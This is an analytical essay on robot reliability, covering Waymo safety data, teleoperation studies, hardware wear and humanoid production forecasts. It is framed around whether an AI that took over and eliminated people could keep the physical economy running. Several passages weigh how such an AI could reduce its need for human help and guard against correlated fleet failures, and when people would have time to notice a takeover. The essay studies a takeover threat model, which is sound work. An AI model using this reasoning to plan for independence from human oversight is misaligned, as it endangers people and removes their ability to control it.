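Halving the failure rate is useful, but robots may need to do it many times. Reducing failures from one attempt in ten to one in a thousand takes nearly seven halvings. Each round of practice would also leave fewer failures to learn from, which is Lee's problem of the last few per cent, but many robots practising at once would collect those failures faster. So far, published results show one large reduction in failures on some hard tasks, which is too little to show how fast further reductions would come.

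*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor model as a generalist with emergent capabilities, meaning abilities it wasn't specifically trained for. A model that did many jobs well without practising each one would remove much of the delay seen at Xiaomi's plant. Generalist and Skild claim that their models can learn a task from a single demonstration, which would also shorten that delay. But a robot that learns a job quickly may not do it reliably, and one that failed one time in ten would still need someone beside it.

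### How often someone has to step in

Success rates from different jobs are easier to compare when converted to working time between failed attempts. The table gives this time for jobs with a known or assumed cycle time. The July rows assume that the cycle time at Xiaomi's station was still 76 seconds, and the BMW row shows Figure's minimum target.

| Job | Failed cycles | Time per cycle | Average working time between failures |
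|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi robots loading nuts, March 2026 | 9.8% | 76 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Xiaomi robots loading nuts, July 2026 | 2% | 76 seconds (assumed) | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| People loading nuts at Xiaomi | 1% (implied) | 76 seconds (assumed) | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Figure 02 loading sheet metal at BMW | 1% (target) | 84 seconds (target) | 2 hours 20 minutes |

By this measure, Xiaomi's robots are not far behind people. But a person who drops a nut can usually see what went wrong, pick it up and try again, or call a colleague if the feeder has jammed. Xiaomi hasn't said what its robots do after a failure. A failure rate of 2 per cent may hardly matter if they can correct most mistakes themselves. Otherwise, someone has to step in about once an hour.

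The number of people this would take depends on how long each visit lasts. The earlier illustration assumed five million robots and half an hour per call for help. At that length, a call from each robot every 63 minutes would require about six million people. If each visit took one minute, about 200,000 people could do the work, provided they were always close by. An AI could therefore reduce its need for human helpers by making robots' mistakes quicker to fix, even if it couldn't make them rarer.

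These estimates are based only on company figures. Digit 4 passed an independent evaluation on a customer's production line, but that evaluation covered safety standards, not how well the robot worked. If the companies' figures are roughly right, humanoids in late 2026 can pick up and place familiar objects at a prepared workstation for whole shifts, with about 98 per cent success on the best-documented jobs. People still set up the station, maintain the robots and presumably deal with many of the failures. Outside such workstations, the best result is a couple of hours of folding laundry in one unfamiliar home.

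None of these jobs involves repairing anything, which is the work self-sufficient AI would depend on most. Nuts from a feeder arrive nearly the same way every time, and the parts from a failed attempt can often be scrapped. A broken pump might have a seized bolt, a cracked pipe or a fault no robot had encountered before, and nobody could remove that variation in advance. A robot that botched the repair could also leave the pump harder to fix.

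## What driverless cars and delivery robots show about the last few per cent

Driverless taxis have a longer and better-documented record than humanoid robots. The leading American company, Waymo, runs about 4,000 cars with nobody in the driver's seat, publishes their mileage and must report their crashes to the US government. Its service is also an intermediate deployment, because the cars keep to chosen areas and people help them when they get stuck.

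### From a demonstration to half a million rides a week

In 2012, when Waymo was still a Google research project, Brooks rode safely along Highway 101 in California in one of its cars. Paying passengers could not take a driverless Waymo on a freeway until late 2025. The company started its public service on ordinary streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, says the service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

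Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first. The company announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and had counted 271.3 million by June 2026. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). Regulators' data show 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026).

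Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five regions within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Unnamed people familiar with its plans say it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even so, half a million rides is about as many as Uber's drivers complete in half an hour.

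This history partly supports both sides of the dispute about robots. The years before 2023, when the cars worked but were not dependable enough to spread, fit Brooks's forecast of decades. The growth since then fits the view that machines multiply quickly once they are good enough. But Waymo buys finished vehicles from an existing car industry and adds computers and sensors, whereas anyone who wants millions of humanoids will first have to build most of the factories.

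### How often the cars crash

Two groups have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, and they used different methods.

Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles. The company counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with police records for human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that about a third are not reported to the police. Its researchers used similar methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, and found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people.

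Teoh and colleagues at IIHS worked independently of Waymo, though they relied on its mileage figures and their paper is still a preprint. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering several companies, and reduced them to 736 separate crashes. Many were tiny scrapes that a human driver would never have reported, so the three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 64 of the crashes that passed this test involved a Waymo with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

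| Study and type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 68% lower | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes with injuries | 81% lower | 68–89% |
| Teoh and colleagues, running into the vehicle ahead | 91% lower | 63–98% |
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 82% lower | 79–85% (calculated) |
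| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower | 85–99% (calculated) |

The last two intervals, calculated from Waymo's totals, are slightly too narrow because they treat the human rate as exact. The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

Both studies find that Waymo's cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, even though the studies count injuries very differently. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.67. In the IIHS study, the figures are 1.49 and 0.28. The human rate is about two and a half times as high in Waymo's comparison, so the choice of benchmark still matters a great deal.

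The car could do little about many of the remaining crashes. The Waymo had already stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and the researchers thought it might have been the main cause of only ten. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions are 96 per cent rarer than for human drivers, while rear-end crashes are only 48 per cent rarer.

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from how the comparison is made. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. The human average includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

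These studies count crashes but not calls for help, which is their larger limitation as evidence about a robot economy. If a car safely stops at a confusing junction and waits for a person to help, neither study counts that as a failure. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers and still need human help to work.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it was no worse. Deaths are so rare that the same test for them would take hundreds of times as many miles.

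Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much longer. Americans then suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher:

3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

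Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough to demonstrate their safety. Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026 because it put its cars into service before reaching that distance and gathered most of the miles with a much larger fleet.

But the calculation assumes nobody died. Federal data for the year to May 2026 include one death in a crash with a Waymo, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death still counts because human death rates include crashes regardless of fault. If this was the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles, which it would reach in spring 2027 at four million miles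 a week.

RAND's figure is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison, with about 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets in the areas where Waymo worked. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one such crash over the study's 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal Waymo crashes means little. Over 271 million miles, they would have had about six. One or two fatal Waymo crashes over that distance would suggest a lower rate, but with a wide margin of error, and each major software change makes the older miles less relevant.

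An AI planning to run power stations without people would have the same difficulty with any rare fault that could destroy one.

### The people who help the cars

Brooks counts three groups of people who step in while a Waymo is working. Customer agents talk to passengers through the car. Remote assistance staff advise the car, which still controls its own movements. They might tell it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. Gig workers hired through an app called Honk go to the car to do things it can't, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Liberal.gr reports that police officers and firefighters in San Francisco have occasionally had to deal with stuck cars. At the depots, people clean, inspect and repair the fleet.

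This help doesn't always work. One evening in 2026, Brooks spent more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support, and the car still dropped him off in the wrong place.

One remote worker can help many cars. To use invented numbers, if every car needs help once an hour and each response takes a worker two minutes, 4,000 cars on the road keep about 133 workers busy.

A ratio of one person to 30 cars would be excellent for a taxi company, which would otherwise pay 30 drivers. It would not help an AI that had killed everyone, because any car that needed someone to close its door would be stuck. That AI would have to eliminate the need for each kind of human help or have another machine provide it. Odd jobs are probably the hardest to hand over, since even closing a car door takes a machine that has a hand and can get to the car.

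### When the whole fleet fails together

Waymo's cars share software, so a situation that one car mishandles can cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas human drivers make mistakes independently.

In May 2026, a man posted videos of his ride through freeway roadworks in San Francisco. He said the car had driven through cones, swerved around lorries and sped away from the police, according to SFist (2026), a local news site. He also claimed that a remote operator had taken control shortly beforehand, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. On 21 May, Waymo suspended all freeway rides in the United States (Reuters, *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes*, 2026). A handful of its cars had failed to recognise freeway roadworks or had driven into them to avoid something else, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

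The cars began to return to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, after ten weeks of software changes, simulation and testing. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami were to follow. SFist reported in July that nobody had been hurt in the freeway incidents.

Waymo said at the time that its cars got through roadworks safely more than 10,000 times a day. To illustrate, if five cars failed in the six months or so after freeway rides began, that would be one failure in about 360,000 passes. The real rate on freeways was probably much higher, because the 10,000 includes roadworks on ordinary streets, but it could still have been very low when Waymo withdrew all its cars from freeways.

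Floods caused a similar problem in the same month. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles, nearly its whole fleet, because a software defect had let some of them drive onto flooded roads, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). It also suspended service in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water.

Crowds can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July, people filled the north side of San Francisco to watch fireworks around the Golden Gate Bridge, and traffic jams lasted for hours. Brooks blames Waymo for the jams, while SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) says only that disabled Waymos were probably at least partly responsible. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked state regulators for new rules on driverless taxis at large events and in emergencies.

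Remote staff are least able to help when many cars need them at once. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that 900 cars are driving in a city and 40 people are on duty to help them. On an ordinary day, about 30 are busy and no car waits long. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 900 cars need help at once, the last one waits 45 minutes. Until then, it may block a junction and hold up the drivers behind it.

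Correlated failures like these would matter more to a robot economy than the average failure rate. Consider 1,000 robots that maintain a power station, each available 99 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, about ten are out of action at any moment, and the chance that more than 30 are is less than one in ten million. If a shared fault instead stops all of them for three and a half days once a year, their average availability is still about 99 per cent, but none of them can maintain the power station during those days. The robots that could repair the others would have the same fault, and the data centre running the AI that could diagnose the fault might lose its electricity.

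An AI could protect itself by running several different kinds of software, testing each update on a few machines first, and keeping some robots in reserve on an older version. These precautions would make it slower and less efficient, but they aren't difficult. They would help less in a situation that is new to every version, such as an unusual flood.

Shared software also has a large advantage, because one correction can reach every machine. After Waymo's engineers improved how its software handled roadworks, they didn't have to retrain thousands of drivers. A fleet like this can therefore fail more widely than human workers, but it can also improve faster. A taxi company can tolerate the ten weeks that Waymo needed, because it can keep its cars on other roads, but a power station could not wait that long.

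### Tesla, Cruise and Starship

Waymo's record is weak evidence of how other companies' cars perform. Tesla has launched a robotaxi service in Austin, but Brooks wrote in July 2026 that every car had a person in a front seat or in another car right behind. If that person prevents crashes, the crash rate measures the car and its supervisor together. Electrek reports that Tesla publishes safety figures without letting outsiders check them. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if a company volunteers its mileage.

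One accident can quickly end a deployment, as it did for Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped running cars without people on board that October. The IIHS researchers counted at least 41 crashes involving its cars that were serious enough to report to the police, but without mileage figures nobody can say whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. Even with those figures, an average crash rate would reveal little about an accident as rare as the one that ended the service.

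Starship's pavement robots move too slowly to pose most of these dangers, but they still aren't common. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said the company was far bigger than when he had visited, but he couldn't say exactly why it hadn't grown faster. He didn't think it had needed a major hardware breakthrough. He suspected that engineers had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that each delivery earned too little to pay for much of this work.

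Brooks adds that at least three people take part in every delivery by these robots. One puts the food in, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator can take over if something goes wrong. He overstates the labour, because a restaurant would have to hand the food to a human courier too, and the operator presumably watches several robots. But the robot has replaced only the courier's trip from the restaurant's door to the customer's, since it can't pick up a bag, ring a bell or climb stairs.

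Starship's slow growth is therefore mostly evidence about profit, which would matter less to an AI with its own factories. But the AI would still have to provide the maintenance that people do for Starship.

### How far driving resembles other work

Driving may be a misleadingly hard test. Waymo's cars share the road with drivers, cyclists and children, who may act unexpectedly, and a serious mistake can kill a stranger. Regulators and mayors can therefore stop a whole fleet over a few incidents. In a closed factory zone like those in *AI 2027*, an AI could keep people off the roads and accept a crash rate that no city would allow. The vehicles could also share their routes with one another. Brooks once expected cities to set aside areas for driverless cars for this reason, but he knows of none that has seriously considered it, except perhaps Singapore. An AI building a new zone could design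 the roads for its vehicles.

Other features make driving easier than most physical work. A car has to avoid objects, whereas a repair robot needs hands to grip, pull and sometimes force them. Roads have standard markings and signs, and Waymo can map them in advance. Carmakers had also spent a century making cars durable before Waymo added its software. Waymo's cars get more than four million miles of practice a week at essentially one task, according to Waymo (2026), and they still met roadworks and floods they couldn't handle. A general-purpose repair robot would have to do thousands of different jobs and would practise most of them far less often.

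A driverless car that can't handle a situation can also usually stop without doing much harm, except in a crowd or on a freeway. Many industrial jobs can't be stopped safely partway through. A robot that stops halfway through replacing a valve may leave the pipe open, and if it shares its software with the rest of the fleet, the robot sent to help may stop at the same point.

The closed zone removes problems caused by the public, but not those that arise from the work itself. It would probably help most with moving materials between factories, which is close to what Waymo already does and could plausibly run with very little human help within a few years. It would help much less with repairing the vehicles, unblocking the machines they supply and dealing with accidents. On public roads people still do all three, and Waymo's safety record, though good, is almost no evidence of how soon robots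 could take over from them.

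## Whether software or hardware holds robots back

Waymo started with cars that already worked, so most of its long delay came from developing the software. Cotra thinks humanoids are also held back mainly by software, while Lee and Brooks think their hardware is inadequate too.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee's main example was the hand. He said robots can already dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands have many touch sensors to help with that. Cotra asked why robots don't have good hands. If a company could build an excellent one for $100 million, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, Lee's position is much stronger.

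### How suddenly a robot workforce could appear

If software is the main obstacle, an update could reach every compatible robot within days, and robots that were nearly useless could be doing real work within a month. If hardware is the obstacle, an AI would have to design, test and manufacture new robot bodies, which would give people more time to notice.

The number of capable robots already built limits how much a sudden breakthrough in control software could change. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. They also made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, but most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners, which couldn't do a job like replacing a pump even with better software. If production of arms has grown steadily at its recent rate, factories have made about four million in the past ten years.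 A breakthrough today could therefore improve millions of arms, most of them fixed in one place, but only tens of thousands of humanoids. In a few years, there will probably be many more humanoids.

### The teleoperation test

One way to tell whether software or hardware is holding a robot back is to have a skilled person teleoperate it. If the person can do a task this way, the hardware is good enough for that task, and better software should be able to do it too.

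The most informative results come from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms on ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, opening a box and scooping rice. People made 40 attempts at each task with each method. The table adds up the results across the tasks, and its times are the sum of the ten average task times.

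| How people did the tasks | Successes in 400 attempts | Time to do all ten once |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 2 min 17 s |
| Control arms with learned guidance | 394 | 14 min 4 s |
| Control arms with force feedback | 360 | 16 min 30 s |
| Control arms without force feedback | 328 | 18 min 10 s |
| Virtual-reality (VR) controls | 309 | 24 min 25 s |

The software behind the learned guidance was trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts. It estimated whether the operator's current movement was likely to end in failure. If so, the control arm gently resisted and nudged the operator's hand in a safer direction. With this help, people succeeded almost as often as they did with bare hands, so the robot's body probably caused few of the failures with the other methods. But the software had trained on these ten tasks and might not help with others. Zhou and colleagues also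 name one comparison method in their protocol and a different one in their results, which leaves some doubt about the details.

Even with guidance, the tasks took about six times as long as they did by hand. At that pace, a robot working 20 hours a day would do about 40 per cent as much as a person does in eight. Other experiments found smaller gaps. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), seven people controlled a multi-fingered robot hand through a phone strapped to the wrist. None had used the system before, but after two minutes of practice all could pick up objects, press chosen piano keys and open an egg carton. They took about three times as long as a person using bare hands at the unhurried pace of a demonstration. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), a task with an eye surgery instrument also took three times as long by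 teleoperation (a median of 111 seconds against 37), though the gap narrowed with practice.

Much of this slowness may come from the controls. In *PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used the same robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. After one learning trial, they averaged 95 seconds when they watched through camera feeds on a monitor and 69 seconds with a VR headset. An AI connected directly to the motors might be faster still. Figure's robots sorted packages almost as fast as a human intern, so their hardware is fast enough for at least one simple job.

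Poor controls can also make capable hardware look incapable. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a robot for tasks such as typing, unplugging a USB device and wiping a whiteboard. Success rates ranged from 71 to 96 per cent across tasks with the best method, and from zero to 50 per cent with the worst. Nobody using the worst method managed to type or wipe the board. A successful teleoperation test is therefore strong evidence for Cotra's view of that task, but a failed one is only weak evidence for Lee's, because the controls may be at fault.

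### Delay and missing touch

Typing was difficult in *DexDirect* partly because the robot responded too late for operators to press a key briefly and let go. By contrast, the VR system in the cylinder experiment by Vats and colleagues had a median delay of 31 milliseconds.

An AI controlling robots from a distant data centre would face delays too. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away would add at least 50 milliseconds to every round trip. The robots in *AI 2027* carry a smaller AI on board, which could make the quick corrections.

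The lack of touch also makes teleoperation harder, but the effect varies. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts when they could feel forces through the control arms and 82 per cent when they could not, though the two sets of arms also differed in other ways. *SwapBot* (2026) tested an interface that showed 12 operators live data from touch sensors while they brushed and cut things. They succeeded more often with it than with a general teleoperation tool and found the work less demanding. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) used touch or force data to correct the fingers' movements automatically. This helped with some tasks and some operators but not others, and the groups were too small to show a consistent benefit.

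### Brooks on touch

Even if a robot passes the teleoperation test, software may not soon match the human operator, who has a lifetime of experience with objects. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots can't get this experience from video.

The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. They detect contact, vibration and slipping, while other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure force. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

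Brooks attributes machine learning's success with speech, images and text to engineers having partly processed the data before the systems learned from it. Speech systems, for example, use compression methods that telephone engineers developed while finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs. People had spent decades or centuries learning to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record and replay touch. A video of someone tightening a screw shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press. Brooks therefore thinks Figure and Tesla, which said in 2025 that they would train robots mainly on such videos, were collecting the wrong data. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

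The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to use her hands with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost it. A robot could learn from other signals from the start. One reader of the essay suggested infrared, ultrasound and motion sensors, and Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing against them, only against relying on ordinary cameras. His claim is therefore much narrower than the essay's title. He could be right about two companies' training plans, and robots with better sensors could still become dexterous.

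In another reply, Brooks gives the better example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object without looking. Repair work often has the same difficulty, since a loose bolt may be behind a pipe, out of the robot's view. A robot could use a camera on a thin probe, or take more of the machine apart, but both would take longer than feeling for the bolt.

### What simple grippers can do

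Cameras have already proved more useful than Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson expected. Holson, whose criticisms of robot training Brooks quotes in the essay, published 15 household challenges for robots in September 2025. One was using a key, which he said required difficult movements within the hand and precise force, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots from Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15 tasks within months. The robots had simple grippers and no force sensors, but their software could estimate force from wrist-camera images of the rubber on the fingers bending or a knife pressing into bread. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

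Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 per cent across its tasks, which is far from reliable. But the company had adapted its general model to most of the tasks with less than nine hours of data each. A model given the same data but without the earlier robot training completed none of the tasks. Since the robots were similar, the difference came from software.

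The robot's hardware could not do two of the hardest tasks, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool. People had guided the robot through each of the other tasks many times to produce training examples, so the hardware had in effect passed the teleoperation test. Software was probably responsible for most of the remaining failures. Holson warned that the robot might also fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and better software should help with that too.

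### Falling robots

Two-legged robots have a separate problem with balance. Brooks explains that most stay upright by using powerful motors to make fast corrections, and that if one falls, its metal legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

Small humanoids seem safe in videos, but the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that its movements involve at least eight times as much energy. A fall would release about 16 times as much energy, because that energy depends on height as well as weight.

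Falls matter most in an intermediate deployment, when robots have to work beside people. Once an AI had no people to protect, a fall would damage only the robot and the equipment around it. Wheels avoid much of the problem on flat floors, and both Brooks and Holson favour them.

### Wear

The teleoperation trials ran for seconds or minutes, so they can't show how long a robot's body would last. According to Brooks, nobody has made hands with jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. He doesn't say how long such hands last, but manufacturers' products are consistent with his view, since most robot hands in industry are still grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

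A robot with more moving parts has more parts that can fail. Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid has 20 to 40 gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Suppose a robot has 30 gearboxes that each last 30,000 hours on average, a lifetime invented for illustration. In a fleet with gearboxes of mixed ages, each robot would need a new gearbox about every 1,000 hours, or every 50 days if it ran 20 hours a day.

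Dexterous hands make this much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move the joints, in each hand. If each lasted 10,000 hours on average (also an invented figure), one of the robot's 100 hand actuators would fail about every 100 hours. Some hands also use cables as tendons to pull the fingers, and these can stretch or fray. Good software could compensate for a slightly stretched cable, but not for a broken one.

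Batteries wear out too. Agility expects Digit 5 to run for 90 minutes per charge and 20 hours a day, so it would need to charge about 13 times a day, or nearly 5,000 times a year. If a battery lasted 3,000 such charges, for example, the robot would need a new one after about seven and a half months. Batteries usually last longer if they never run fully down, so the real interval depends on how much charge the robot uses each time.

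Heat limits how hard a robot can work. An electric motor draws current even when it is holding a heavy object still. Holding twice the weight takes roughly twice the current, which produces about four times as much heat in the motor's windings. The robot may then have to rest or carry less, or it may need bigger motors, which add weight.

Robot hands don't heal the way human hands do, so even minor damage remains until someone replaces the part. Replacing parts could work well if they were cheap and easy to swap. But if hands lasted 1,000 hours, a million robots working 20 hours a day would use up nearly 15 million hands a year.

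### What better AI could fix, and what it couldn't

Better AI could quickly reduce clumsy movements, unnoticed mistakes and failures in unfamiliar rooms, because these are mostly software problems. It might also reduce wear by moving robots more gently and spotting faults early. But if an update made robots much more useful, their owners would run them more, and parts that had lasted years in a laboratory might wear out in months.

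Software alone could not give existing robots narrower grippers, new touch sensors or stronger fingers. An AI could design these quickly, but someone would still have to make and fit them. Where parts wear out too soon, the AI would also have to find out whether the new ones lasted longer.

An AI could avoid some of the remaining limits by changing the workplace. In a forum comment, someone who reported having worked on data-centre reliability at Google wrote that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably was "really, really hard". Reseating means unplugging a small connector and pushing it back in properly, and the commenter didn't say whether the robot's hand or its software was the problem. A new data centre could use larger connectors designed for grippers, like the bigger knobs that Lee suggested. But an AI that took over suddenly would start with millions of cables and machines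 designed for human hands, and something would have to keep them working during the conversion.

The most useful teleoperation test of whether AI could be self-sufficient would be a repair in which skilled operators try to replace a worn gearbox in one humanoid using only another humanoid of the same model. If they succeeded, existing robot bodies could do at least some of their own maintenance, and Cotra would be right about one of the tasks that matter most. If they failed even with several good sets of controls, robots of that kind would need better hands, or joints that are easier to repair, before any software could keep them running without people.

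## How fast robots could be built and kept running

An AI could do little with humanoid robots while only a few thousand existed, even if they could repair each other. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated how long production would take to catch up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand for them almost unlimited.

### Robot production today

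The starting point differs enormously between types of robot, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

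If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI considers this very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and few of today's buyers want humanoids for ordinary work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers already use them for inspection and security.

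Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*) to about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000, and Tao and Zhang (2026) report an even higher count in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The counts probably differ partly because sources define humanoids differently. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots that have a human-like torso but roll on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

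Growth has stayed close to the trend. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which means a doubling time of about seven months. But few of these robots make or move goods. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), 13 per cent of shipments went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, while more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data.

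Manufacturers' forecasts can be far too high. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,000 by the end of September. To reach even 40,000, it would have to ship more than five times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third.

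### What wars did to production

To estimate how a surge in demand would change these trends, Epoch AI looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand. The table gives yearly growth in output as a multiple, so 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much as the year before.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
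| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |

In the most comparable cases, the growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Output of four-legged robots now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A similar increase would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double roughly every five to seven months. By the same method, Epoch AI estimates that output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months.

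Wartime production is only a rough guide to how fast robots could be built. The drone figures look low compared with the roughly fivefold increase Ukraine claims for its own drone production since 2024. Robots that could replace most manual workers might also attract far more money than any wartime product. But wartime governments could order companies to change what they made, and the American synthetic-rubber industry still took four years to build.

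### Factories and gearboxes

Building new factories is the first delay. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. Building a factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

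Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate is based on Agility's factory in Oregon and assumes it makes 6,000 humanoids a year. The factory is meant to make 10,000 but currently makes at most about 500, and at that rate 10 million robots would need at least 12 times as much space. The assumption is still reasonable, because a factory making 6,000 a year would produce about as many robots per square foot as car plants produce cars.

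Parts are a tighter limit. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, so cameras will not run short, but it makes only about three million of the precision planetary gearboxes that humanoids need in heavily loaded joints such as the thigh. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if all the gearboxes go to humanoids. The supply of cycloidal gearboxes, another type, sets the same limit. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes or more.

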